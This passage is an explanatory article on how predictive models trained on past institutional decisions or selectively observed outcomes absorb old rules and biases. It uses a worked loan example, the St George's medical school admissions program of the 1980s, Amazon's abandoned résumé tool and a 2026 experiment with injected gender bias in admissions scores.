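# How models trained on past decisions learn an institution's old rules

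## How an old decision rule gets into a model

Many banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies train statistical models on records of people and the decisions staff made about them, then use the models to rank or decide new cases. Such a model can learn the rule, written or unwritten, that staff followed, without its builders intending it. This can happen even when the builders leave out the information the rule depended on.

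### Terms

*Logged decisions* are records of cases with the decision each one received, and sometimes with what happened afterwards. The *logging policy* is the rule or human practice that produced those decisions. The term comes from work on recommender systems and similar software. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, use it for the system that served recommendations while a platform collected its data, and note that other researchers call it the behaviour policy. On a streaming platform, engineers choose the probability of each recommendation and can store it. A loan office's logging policy is a mixture of written criteria, habit and individual judgement, and no one has recorded how likely each decision was.

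To train a model, developers supply recorded facts about each case (the features) and something to predict (the label). A *decision label* records what the institution decided, such as "approved" or "investigated". An *outcome label* records what happened later, such as repayment, job performance or death. Developers tend to use decision labels where the quality they care about is hard to measure. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, give hiring, university admissions and content moderation as examples of such fields. A British medical school was already sorting applicants with a program built on old admission files in the 1980s, according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

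Outcome labels have a different weakness, which is that many people never get one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that wanted to automate very small loans. Loan officers had made the past decisions, and repayment data existed only for the loans they approved. D'Amour could check whether a borrower had defaulted when the model would have refused someone the officers approved, but had no repayment data when the model favoured someone the officers had refused. Outcome labels that exist only for people who received a certain decision are called *selective labels*, a term D'Amour credits to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. Bail decisions create the same problem, since a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases that defendant.

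An *unrecorded input* is anything the old decision-makers used that is missing from the data given to the model, such as an applicant's manner at interview, a remark on the telephone, or a field that the legal department deleted. A *proxy* is a recorded feature that stands in for another one because the two are correlated. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of names on a résumé, which can reveal gender, as can a person's browsing history. Most of the literature uses the word only for proxies of legally protected traits, but a postcode or a doctor's hunch can have proxies too. *Label bias* is a systematic gap between the recorded label and the quantity it is meant to measure.

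### The formula

Write x for the recorded features of a case and r for the rule's unrecorded input. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, training on decision labels yields an estimate of how often the institution approved cases with features x. The law of total probability splits that number in two:

$$f(x) = P(\text{approve} \mid x) = \sum_r P(\text{approve} \mid x, r)\, P(r \mid x)$$

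The factor P(approve | x, r) is the old rule as staff applied it, including the unrecorded input r. The factor P(r | x) is the probability that a case with features x has a given value of r. The model implicitly estimates this probability, even though no developer asked for an estimate of r and no line of code computes one, because the best fit to the approvals is the old rule averaged over the possible values of r, weighted by how likely each is given the features.

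Actuaries know the same identity from insurance, where European rules bar insurers from pricing by gender. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) shows that if an insurer only drops the gender field, the new price is an average of the old gender-specific prices, weighted by the probability of each gender given everything else on the form.

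The rule comes back this way only if staff treated people differently according to r even when their recorded features were the same, and the recorded features carry some information about r. If they carry none, P(r | x) is the same for everybody, so the model averages over r in the same way for everyone. A correlation between the features and r is not enough by itself. Lindholm and colleagues construct a case in which one rating feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the protected trait, but dropping the trait does no harm because expected claims depend only on a different feature.

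Real files hold dozens or hundreds of features, and the more there are, the closer P(r | x) tends to come to zero or one. At that limit, f(x) is the old rule. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) points out that features that each look innocent can form a proxy in combination. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) concludes that if the target is associated with a protected trait, any sufficiently accurate model reproduces the association, whether or not developers exclude the trait. So when the labels are past decisions, a higher accuracy score can mean that the model copies the old practice more closely.

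### A thousand loan applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans. Loan officers approve 20% of the 300 who live in district D and 80% of the other 700. The file given to the model omits the district but includes a feature S, say an account at a particular savings bank, which 240 people in D and 70 people elsewhere have. The officers ignore S, so they approve 20% of applicants in D and 80% elsewhere, whether or not the applicants have it.

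| Group | Applicants | Approved by officers | Model's score | Decision with a 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In D, with S | 240 | 48 | 33.5% | refuse |
| In D, without S | 60 | 12 | 74.8% | approve |
| Outside D, with S | 70 | 56 | 33.5% | refuse |
| Outside D, without S | 630 | 504 | 74.8% | approve |

Of the 310 people with S, 240 (77.4%) live in D, so their score is 0.774 × 20% + 0.226 × 80% = 33.5%. Of the 690 without S, only 8.7% live in D, and the same calculation gives 74.8%. Having S therefore lowers an applicant's score by about 41 points, although no officer ever looked at it. If analysts put the district back into the data, this effect falls to zero. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) treats this kind of change in a feature's estimated effect when analysts add the missing attribute as direct evidence that the feature is acting as a proxy.

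The model's scores soften the rule, averaging 41.8% in D and 70.7% outside, a gap of 29 points compared with 60 in the officers' decisions. But a bank has to say yes or no, and it usually does this by approving everyone above a cut-off. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) explains that the cut-off may come from a budget or from weighing one kind of error against the other. With a cut-off of 50%, the bank approves 60 of the 300 people in D (still 20%) and 630 of the 700 outside (90%), which widens the gap to 70 points.

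The rule has also changed. It now affects people it never covered, since the bank refuses all 70 outsiders with S, 56 of whom the officers approved. It no longer affects some people it did cover, since all 60 residents of D without S get loans, including 48 whom the officers turned down. It has also changed from a tendency into a strict cut-off. The officers approved one in five residents of D, so something else about an applicant could still affect the decision, which is no longer possible with the model. An auditor who compared approval rates in D before and after would find 20% both times and might conclude that nothing had changed there, even though 48 of the 60 residents whom the officers approved are now refused.

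The hardening depends on the bank's cut-off. Any cut-off between 33.5% and 74.8% gives the result above. At 30%, the bank would approve everybody and the district rule would disappear.

The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, acknowledges that a model trained on past decisions can smooth out the inconsistencies of the people who made them, so some would call the loss of leeway an improvement. In the chapter's example, software grades essays more consistently than teachers do. But because good essays tend to have sophisticated vocabulary, a program that rewards it may match the teachers' marks quite well without checking whether an essay is logical or its facts correct. The chapter concludes that such systems can be "both too much like human decision makers and too different from them", and both faults are present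 in the loan example.

A model can also keep applying a rule after the institution repeals it. Suppose the bank forbids its officers to consider the district. A model fitted to last year's files will still refuse the 310 people with S. If the bank later retrains on the model's own decisions, the new log will show everyone with S refused and everyone else approved, so the next model can fit it perfectly. An unrecorded habit about a district will then have become a recorded and perfectly consistent rule about savings accounts. Liu and colleagues cite a related warning by Koepke and Robinson, who in 2018 used the term "zombie predictions" for defendants' risk scores that are too high because they are based on data from before reforms such as changes to bail.

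The algebra is the same whether r is a prejudice or a sound observation. If the officers had refused people after noticing forged payslips, a model that partly reconstructed their suspicions would be somewhat useful to the bank, though it would still refuse honest people who shared features with the forgers.

### Three routes from the rule to the model

So far the label has been the decision itself. Old rules also get into models trained on outcomes, by different mechanisms that call for different remedies. A causal diagram in *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) helps to distinguish these mechanisms. It has five elements: the recorded features X; the context Z that people use but the model lacks, which is the r of the formula; the decision D; what decision-makers care about, Y\*, such as creditworthiness; and the label Y found in the data. Guerdan and colleagues call Y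 a proxy for Y\*, but here "proxy" means only a stand-in feature, and Y is called the label.

Arrows in the diagram represent causal effects. X and Z both influence D. The most important question is whether another arrow runs from D to Y and Y\*, that is, whether the decision affects the outcome. Guerdan and colleagues list five sources of bias. Measurement error, a systematic difference between Y and Y\*, can occur with or without that arrow. The other four occur only when the arrow is present: selective labels, selection bias (X or Z influenced who received which decision), intervention effects (the decision changed the outcome) and confounding (Z influenced both the decision and the outcome).

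**Copying decisions.** In the loan example, the label Y is the officers' decision D. In the framework's terms, this is the most extreme form of measurement error, because the label records what officers did, while the bank wants to know who will repay. More data of the same kind cannot help, and neither can a test on held-out cases, because it compares the model with the same label. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the "Oracle Test" of Chouldechova and colleagues, which is to imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask which worries remain. When the label is a decision, that model would reproduce the officers' decisions exactly, so every complaint about those decisions would remain. Decisions can still be useful as labels in selected cases. In one method from the framework's catalogue, De-Arteaga and colleagues substitute the experts' decision for the recorded outcome only where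 experts decide consistently. This works if the consistent experts are right, but it would fail badly in a bank whose officers all shared the same view of district D.

**Learning outcomes only for people the rule selected.** Here the label is a real outcome, but the old rule determined who has one. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, write the effect as a reweighting. Leaving out their separate symbol for sensitive traits, the data a lender collects under an old policy π₀ follow

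$$P_{\pi_0}(x, y) \propto P(y \mid x)\; \pi_0(\text{approve} \mid x)\; P(x)$$

If officers relied only on recorded features, the middle factor changes how many examples there are of each kind of person but not the repayment rate P(y | x). The harm then occurs where examples are few or absent. A lender that refused an entire group has no repayment data on it, so the model's predictions for that group are extrapolation. Statisticians call the missing condition *overlap*, meaning that the logging policy must sometimes have taken each action for each kind of case. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a cut-off learned from such data can stay worse than the best available one, and they propose approving some doubtful applicants at random to fill the gaps.

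Unrecorded inputs add to the problem by distorting the outcomes themselves. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, analyze this effect for heart disease, which leaves traces on an electrocardiogram (ECG) in only some cases. Doctors test a patient whose ECG looks normal mostly when something else worries them, and the ECG file does not record what it was. In their notation, a is the chance of testing for a patient with ECG-invisible disease and b is the chance for a patient without it. Among tested patients with a given ECG, the odds of invisible disease are the ordinary odds multiplied by a/b. Among untested patients, the multiplier is (1 − a)/(1 − b), which is below one whenever a exceeds b.

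The effect can be large. In one simulated testing rule, 90% of patients with invisible disease and 10% of the others show warning signs outside the ECG. Doctors test 90% of patients with these signs. They test the other patients at a rate that rises from 5% for the healthiest-looking ECGs to 90% for the worst-looking. If 10% of all patients have invisible disease, 43.1% of tested patients with the healthiest-looking ECGs are ill, compared with 41.5% of those with the worst-looking. A model fitted perfectly to tested patients would therefore rank the healthiest-looking ECGs as riskier than the worst-looking. Among untested patients, the illness rates are 7.2% and 41.5%, respectively.

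Schubert and colleagues found a similar pattern in hospital data. They trained three ECG models on patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries, to predict who would then have a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. Among catheterised patients, the models had an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. Among untested patients, the models scored 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting major cardiac events within 30 days, which is worse than chance. This drop alone would be weak evidence, because the two outcomes are different and a cardiac event doesn't prove that doctors missed a blockage. A second comparison is more convincing because it keeps the patients the same and changes only the training label. Models trained on forms of the disease that show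 clearly on an ECG scored 0.680 to 0.709, while one trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, scored 0.310.

By the same algebra, a model trained on the results of those selected may come to favour a group that selectors held to a higher standard, because its members who got through may outperform the rest. There is no general statistical fix for these distortions. When a judge acts on information outside the record, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only a range of possible values for an algorithm's performance. Getting a single figure requires assuming that, among people with the same recorded features, whether a person's outcome is known is unrelated to what that outcome would be.

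**Learning outcomes that the decision changed.** In this case everyone may have an outcome label, and the label may be accurate. The trouble is that the institution acted on people in the meantime. Write Y(1) for what happens to a person who receives some help and Y(0) for what happens without it. A model trained on pooled records learns

$$E[Y \mid x] = P(D{=}1 \mid x)\,E[Y(1) \mid x, D{=}1] + P(D{=}0 \mid x)\,E[Y(0) \mid x, D{=}0]$$

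and the logging policy sits in the formula as the weights. Take a college that tutors 80% of students who arrive with weak grades and none of the others, choosing at random among the weak. Without tutoring, half of the weak students would fail; with it, 15% do. Their recorded failure rate is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 50% = 22%. The other students fail at a rate of 25%. A model trained on these records ranks the weak students as the safer group, and a college that allotted tutoring by the model's scores would take it away from the people whom it had been keeping afloat. Hospital records have produced the same inversion, with asthma appearing to protect pneumonia patients whom doctors had in fact treated more intensively.

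Predicting only Y(0), the outcome without help, would avoid the inversion. Liu and colleagues recommend such models because they stay valid when the institution changes how often it intervenes. The models need overlap, which the college has for weak students because it left a fifth of them untutored. They also need the decision to tutor to have been effectively random among students with the same recorded features. If the tutors had picked the weak students who seemed most motivated, the untutored fifth would be less motivated than weak students in general, and a model fitted to them would overstate the risk for the other weak students.

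## An admissions program that copied its selectors: St George's, 1979 to 1988

For much of the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a computer program to choose which applicants to interview. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote the program to reproduce the grades that the school's selection panel gave to application forms. The panel had been marking down women and people with non-European names, and the program did the same. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under Britain's Race Relations Act, found the school guilty of discrimination.

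### Building the program

About 2,000 people applied each year for 150 places. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial on the Commission's findings, reports that the school interviewed about a quarter of applicants and made offers to roughly 70% of those it interviewed. The school therefore rejected about ten applicants on the form alone for every one it rejected after an interview.

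Franglen, one of the people who read the forms, wanted to save time and hoped a program would remove inconsistencies between selectors. He studied how he and his colleagues graded applicants, wrote a program to grade them the same way, and kept modifying it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, in 1979 the program and the panel both graded that year's applicants, and the results matched closely enough to satisfy the school's administrators. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

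The usual figure for the match between the program and the panel is 90 to 95%, but sources differ on what it measured. Lowry and Macpherson call it a correlation with the panel's gradings, while IEEE Spectrum reports that the program agreed with the panel 90 to 95% of the time. That rate of agreement would be less impressive than it sounds, because the panel rejected three quarters of applicants, so a program that rejected everybody would have agreed with it 75% of the time. Both versions compare the program only with the panel's own decisions. Accounts of the case mention no check on whether applicants with good scores became good students or doctors.

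It is also unclear whether Franglen set the weights himself or used a statistical procedure. Lowry and Macpherson describe a careful analysis of the staff's choices and then changes to the program until its scores matched the staff's. Buckley (2016) writes in *Racist AI behaviour is not a new problem* that the school trained the program on admissions data from previous years, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 43* lists the technique as machine learning. Franglen told colleagues that the rules came from past admissions data, which fits both versions. Lowry and Macpherson's editorial is the stronger source because it appeared within weeks of the Commission's report, whereas Buckley retells a story heard from the AI researcher Margaret Boden in 2010. If the editorial is right, Franglen used trial and error to find the kind of weights a regression would calculate.

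Whether the weights were fitted by regression or set by hand made little difference to the applicants, because both methods adjust the weights until the scores resemble the panel's. It matters more for establishing who knew about the penalty for foreign names, because a regression can introduce one without anyone noticing, while a programmer who sets weights by hand has to type it in.

### Reading race from a name

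Applicants used a national form from the Universities Central Council on Admissions, which did not ask about race, so St George's inferred it from surname and place of birth. The program used two categories, "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian". An applicant could lose 15 points for a non-European name, IEEE Spectrum reports, and women lost an average of three points. These penalties applied regardless of academic results. Buckley says applicants with working-class postcodes were also disadvantaged, which the other accounts do not mention.

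Franglen's program had to reconstruct almost none of the information the selectors had used. They had read the same form, which had no race question, so they too must have relied largely on names and birthplaces to infer race. This helps explain why the program could match their decisions so well.

Later evidence suggests that selectors elsewhere also responded to names. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* (McManus, Richards and colleagues, 1995) followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did. Surname should not have been the better predictor if minority applicants had been losing out only through some other disadvantage associated with their ethnic origin.

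A rule based on names misses some of the people it targets and catches others by accident. Aggrey Burke, one of the two lecturers who reported the program, was a Black psychiatrist born in Jamaica. His surname would have passed as European, so only his birthplace would have counted against him. A white woman who had taken a Pakistani surname by marriage would have been marked down for her name.

### How the rule came to light

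William Evans, the junior administrator who ran the program, raised concerns about it in 1984. *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020) quotes an internal memo recording that Evans's manager told him to keep the matter confidential, "lest Dr Collier should hear of it". Joe Collier was a senior lecturer known for working on discrimination. A senior committee had reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it, and had seen nothing wrong. According to IEEE Spectrum, staff noticed in a later internal review that name and place of birth affected the score. Franglen assured them that the effect on selection would be marginal.

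Meanwhile Collier and Burke took the lists of students sitting final examinations at 11 London medical schools in 1982, 1983 and 1984 and sorted the names into European and non-European. Gulliver (2019), in *Psychiatrist who started a quiet revolution in medicine*, explains that they counted doubtful names as European and checked photographs where they could. Their results, published in 1986, showed that 12% of the students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. The Royal Free had the highest share, which Gulliver gives as 14% and some other accounts as 16%.

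St George's therefore looked like one of the better schools, but such figures leave out the people who applied and failed. Take two imaginary schools that each interview 500 of 2,000 applicants and treat everyone alike afterwards. The first has 400 minority applicants and interviews 60 of them, or 15%, while interviewing 27.5% of the rest. The second has 100 minority applicants and interviews 25, the same rate as everyone else. Minority students will make up 12% of the intake at the first school and 5% at the second, although only the first discriminates. Nobody could compare interview rates at the real schools in this way, because the national form did not record race. Lowry and Macpherson found it ironic that protecting minorities should require asking applicants to identify themselves, but they backed the Commission's recommendation to add the question.

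The survey did not lead directly to the program. Collier had noticed a handwritten number on applicants' forms at interviews, guessed that it decided who got an interview, and written four letters to the dean about it. In November 1986 he walked past an open door and saw Evans processing applications, with questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen. At Collier's request, Evans entered the same applicant twice, and the score was 19 as a Caucasian man and 37 as a non-Caucasian woman. Lower scores were better, and Evans said that the school would interview the first candidate and reject the second. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties that IEEE Spectrum reports. Franglen then came into the room, and when Collier told him the program was illegal, he replied, "It used to be worse."

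The questions on the screen suggest that a clerk looked at the name and birthplace and typed in the applicant's race. According to IEEE Spectrum, the program did the classification itself. IEEE Spectrum also reports that the two lecturers learned of the problem through the internal review, while Collier describes a chance discovery. Collier is the better witness to how they learned of it, though he was writing 34 years later. *Remembering Dr Aggrey Burke FRCPsych 1943 2025* by City St George's, the university the school now belongs to, like Collier, puts the survey first, then the evidence from inside St George's, then the report to the Commission.

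Collier and Burke wrote to the Commission, which opened an inquiry and examined the program. It concluded that St George's may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its roughly 2,000 applicants each year purely because of their sex or race. That is 3% of applicants, but if the number of interviews was fixed, up to 60 of about 500 interviews a year went to people the program would have ranked lower without the penalties. The Commission criticised the staff, many of whom did not know what the program contained, and recommended that no one person should have sole charge of any stage of selection. It chose not to serve the school with a formal notice. St George's tried to trace people it might have wronged and offered places to three of them.

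In a newspaper report of the time quoted by Buckley, a spokesperson for the Commission said there was no reason to think the selectors at St George's were more discriminatory than those elsewhere. Prejudice was unusually easy to prove at St George's because the school had automated its selection. The program had a list of weights that could be read, and Collier could give it the same form twice, changing only the race or sex. Other schools still had people reading the forms, who left no such list and would probably have noticed a repeated form.

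### The case for copying a judge

Research supported Franglen's idea that a program might improve on the panel by being more consistent. Psychologists had built statistical models of expert judges and found that such a model often predicts outcomes better than the expert it imitates.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of those scores to the psychologist's judgements, without using the real diagnoses. The psychologists' judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the models' predictions.

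The psychologist Robyn Dawes found the same thing in university admissions. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) describes 111 graduate students whom the University of Oregon's psychology department admitted in the 1960s and its teachers later rated on a five-point scale. The admissions committee's ratings of these students had a correlation of 0.19 with the teachers' ratings. A linear model of the committee's ratings, which used only examination scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's previous college, had a correlation of 0.25. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, note that even single variables outperformed the committee.

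The reason is simple algebra. Let J be a judge's rating, m the fitted model's version of it, and e whatever is left over, so that J = m + e. Let R be the correlation between J and m. An ordinary least-squares fit leaves e uncorrelated with m, and the judge's correlation with the outcome is then

$$r_J = R\,r_m + \sqrt{1-R^2}\;r_e$$

where r_m and r_e are the correlations of m and e with the outcome. If e is only tiredness, mood and the order of the pile, r_e is zero and the judge does worse than the model by a factor of R. The judge wins only if e contains enough real insight. Goldberg found that it did contain some, since the psychologists were picking up valid patterns that a weighted sum cannot express. On average, though, the noise cost them more than the insight gained them.

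At St George's there was less noise to remove. Suppose the 90 to 95% figure was a correlation, R, and everything the program failed to reproduce was random error. The program's correlation with applicants' later performance would then have been the panel's divided by R, or 5 to 11% higher. If the panel's correlation was 0.20, the program's would have been 0.21 or 0.22.

Errors that the judges share, however, end up in m. Suppose three selectors read the form of an applicant with a non-European name who deserves a score of 20. All three add 15 points for the name. Their individual errors are −4, +1 and +3, so they give 31, 36 and 38. A model fitted to many such gradings learns to give this applicant 35, because the individual errors average out and the shared 15 points remain. If the interview cut-off is 33, only the selector who gave 31 would have let the applicant through. The applicant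 had a one-in-three chance of being assigned that selector and has no chance with the model, which is the same hardening as in the loan example.

If a program gave this applicant the deserved 20, a comparison with the panel's grades would count that score as an error. Comparing scores with later outcomes is a better test, but only if the outcomes are free of the same error. The teachers who rated the Oregon students belonged to the same department as the committee that had admitted them. If the teachers and the committee had shared a prejudice, a model that contained it would have looked more accurate. The ratings were also selective labels, since nobody could rate the applicants the committee had turned away.

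Dawes also tested models whose weights were random numbers, except that each variable counted in the sensible direction, so that better grades always helped. These correlated 0.30 with the psychiatric diagnoses and 0.39 with the ratings of graduate students, about as well as the models of the judges in the first case and much better in the second. Models that weighted every variable equally did better still, at 0.34 and 0.48. This weakens the argument for copying judges in particular, because the advantage of the models of judges came mostly from applying sensible variables in the same way every time, and very little from the weights learned from the judges.

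St George's could have had that consistency without using the panel's past gradings. It could have chosen its criteria openly, left out surname, birthplace and sex, and weighted the rest equally. That program would have looked worse than Franglen's in the 1979 comparison, because it would have disagreed with the panel whenever the panel penalised an applicant for a foreign name.

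## Amazon's résumé model and an experiment with known bias

Amazon's abandoned recruiting software is a standard example of a hiring model that discriminated against women. Commentators usually say it copied the company's past hiring preferences, but Amazon never published the data that could confirm this. In May 2026 Isley and colleagues reported an experiment that helps in judging this explanation. They added a known bias to the scores of real university applications and trained models on the result. The models reproduced the bias almost exactly. They also found that a model can favour one sex even when the scores it learned from are fair.

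### What Amazon built

Most public information about Amazon's résumé model comes from a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which cites five anonymous people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team at Amazon wrote programs to search the web for promising candidates and rate them from one to five stars. The team, which grew to about a dozen people in Edinburgh, built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location. It trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms in résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men.

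By 2015 Amazon knew that its models' ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants had, such as writing various kinds of code, and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. The team made the models neutral towards the terms it had found, but could not be sure that they would not discriminate in other ways. The models also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, almost at random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

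Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at them. Both accounts could be true, depending on what counts as evaluating a candidate. Amazon has since described using other machine-learning tools to advance some applicants for certain jobs before a recruiter reads their résumés.

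### The usual explanation

In *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman (2018) argues that software asked to find résumés like those of Amazon's mostly male engineers was almost bound to reproduce the existing workforce, and that it passed on human bias in a form that looked objective. In *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System*, Meyer (2018) says the system began to favour men because most of the résumés in its training data came from men.

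An imbalance of that kind does not produce a penalty by itself. Suppose a company receives 9,000 résumés from men and 1,000 from women and hires 5% of each group. The word "women's" will be as common among the people it hired as among those it rejected, so penalising the word would not help a model tell hires from rejections. Now suppose the team instead trains the model to find people who resemble the 500 employees, 10% of whom are women. If women are 30% of the people whose résumés the software finds on the web, "women's" will be about a third as common among employees as among these candidates, and the model will penalise it even though the recruiters treated men and women equally.

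The explanation for the penalty depends on what the models were trained to predict, which Dastin does not report. If they predicted past decisions, such as whether Amazon had hired the person, biased recruiters could have caused the penalty. If they measured resemblance to employees, the penalty could have come from who had applied.

### Adding a known bias to real applications

Isley and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by creating the bias themselves. They took 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy from the 2025–26 admissions round. Each application contained a résumé, transcripts, three letters of recommendation and short essays, and admissions officers had scored it from 4 to 20. Most scores were between 10 and 17. For the experiment, the researchers treated these scores as the truth.

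They then made a second, biased set of scores. For each applicant, they drew a random number with an average of b and a standard deviation of 1, then added it to men's scores and subtracted it from women's. They varied b from 0 to 2.5. Men gain b on average and women lose b, so the largest setting moves the two groups' averages five points apart.

The researchers converted the documents into text embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a document, and documents with similar content get similar lists. The researchers used about 1,000 numbers per applicant, including some structured data such as test scores, and left out gender and other explicit demographic fields. They then predicted the biased scores with ridge regressions, which are weighted sums fitted with a penalty on large weights. They predicted each applicant's score with a model that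 had not been trained on that applicant.

### The correspondence test

They measured the bias of these models with a correspondence test, a method that social scientists developed to study human decision-makers. Researchers submit applications that are identical except for a cue to race or sex, and compare the responses. In a well-known study by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, employers called back applicants named Emily or Greg significantly more often than applicants named Lakisha or Jamal with the same résumés. Joe Collier ran a correspondence test with a single case when he entered one applicant twice at St George's.

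With a model, researchers can run the test on every application. Isley and colleagues had a language model mark each cue to the applicant's gender and supply male, female and neutral alternatives. The cues included pronouns, titles, family terms such as "daughter", job titles such as "waitress", and fraternity or sorority membership. A second model looked for cues that the first had missed. Because home countries were prominent in the documents, the researchers replaced each name with the name of a past applicant from the same country.

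Write T(x, m) for the male version of application x and T(x, f) for the female version. If h is the model's score, its bias is the average difference between the two:

$$\text{bias}_T(h) = E[\,h(T(X,m)) - h(T(X,f))\,]$$

A positive number means the model favours men. The measure covers only what the edit changes. The researchers deliberately left professions and interests unchanged, so if a woman's text mentioned nursing or ballet, the male version did too.

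### How much of the bias gets through

Let μ(x) be the best prediction of the true score from the embedding of application x, and let π(x) be the probability, given that embedding, that the applicant is a man. The best prediction of the biased score, ν(x), adds b with probability π(x) and subtracts it otherwise:

$$\nu(x) = \mu(x) + b\,\pi(x) - b\,(1-\pi(x)) = \mu(x) - b + 2b\,\pi(x)$$

This is the formula from the loan example, with gender as the unrecorded input. Subtracting the female version's score from the male version's removes the constant −b and leaves the paper's first result:

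$$\text{bias}_T(\nu) = \text{bias}_T(\mu) + 2b \cdot E[\,\pi(T(X,m)) - \pi(T(X,f))\,]$$

The model's bias equals the bias it would have had if trained on the true scores, plus 2b times the change the edit makes to the inferred probability of being male. The more an embedding reveals about gender, the more of the added bias the model learns.

These embeddings revealed gender almost perfectly. Switching an application from female to male raised the inferred probability that the applicant was male by 91.2 percentage points on average. A separate model that predicted gender from the embeddings had an AUROC of 99.6%. The documents still contained names and pronouns, so leaving out the gender field did almost nothing to hide gender.

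The model trained on true scores had a bias of −0.67 points, slightly against men. The formula therefore predicts a bias of −0.67 + 2 × 0.912 × b, which is 1.15 points in favour of men at b = 1 and 3.89 at b = 2.5. The biases the researchers measured by editing the applications matched these predictions almost perfectly.

By the same formula, the bias is zero when b is about 0.37. Women are then 0.73 points behind men in the labels, but a correspondence test would find no bias, because the added bias cancels the existing one. An employer could not conclude from such a result that its past decisions had been fair.

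The researchers supposed that the programme admits the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted scores, about 222 people. As b rose, the share of women in the admitted class fell steeply, reaching almost zero at b = 2.5. The average true score of the class also fell, because less qualified men took the places of more qualified women.

Because the researchers had added the bias, they knew how much of it came from the labels, which nobody can know about Amazon. But the bias was artificial, since it depended only on sex and was on average the same for every woman. A real selector might mark down only women with career breaks, or only those applying in certain subjects, and the simple formula would no longer hold. The evidence also comes from one programme in one year. The algebra applies to other institutions wherever its assumption holds, but the figure of 91.2 points is specific to these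 applications and these embeddings.

### Bias from a missing qualification

The −0.67 needs an explanation of its own, because the model that produced it learned from the true scores. The paper's second result gives one. For a model that is a weighted sum of features,

$$\text{bias}_T(h) = s^{\top}\alpha$$

where s lists how far each feature moves, on average, when an application changes from female to male, and α lists the weights that best predict the score. Multiply each movement by its weight and add up the products. The bias is zero if the features that move have no weight, or if their effects cancel out.

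A model trained on fair scores can still learn to give weight to gender if its data leave out something relevant. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Suppose a committee gives two extra points to anyone who has done public service, and that 60% of female applicants and 40% of male applicants have done some. If the embeddings reveal gender but not public service, the best prediction adds 1.2 points for a woman and 0.8 for a man. Changing a man's name to a woman's then raises the predicted score by 0.4 points, although the committee treated the sexes alike. A man who did public service even gets less credit for it than a woman who did none. Gender stands in for public service here, just as a savings account stood in for a district in the loan example.

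Some evidence suggests that it happened here. Isley and colleagues also trained "kitchen sink" models, which combined the embeddings with several hundred detailed measures of each applicant's grades, work history and letters. These models had virtually no bias when trained on the true scores. If the admissions officers had simply preferred women, adding grades should not have removed the effect, because the embeddings still revealed who was a woman. The researchers conclude that the bias lay in the embeddings, which lacked relevant facts about applicants' academic records, and that the officers' scores were probably fair.

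The same thing could have happened at Amazon. The models could have given "women's" a negative weight even if every recruiter had judged men and women by the same standard. This would have happened if male applicants had, on average, more of some qualification that mattered for the job and that the 50,000 terms captured badly. It is plausible that Amazon's models lacked important information, given how often they recommended unqualified people. But no one has identified the missing qualification, and recruiters' prejudice is just as possible an explanation. Both could also have contributed.

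The effect on the women whom the models marked down would have been the same under either explanation, but the remedy depends on which one is right. If recruiters had been biased, Amazon would have needed different labels, or features that could not carry the bias. If the models lacked data on a qualification, Amazon would have needed to record it, and fairer recruiters would not have helped. To investigate, the company could have added job-relevant features to see whether the penalty shrank, and shown its recruiters pairs of résumés that differed only in gender.

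### Four ways to remove the bias

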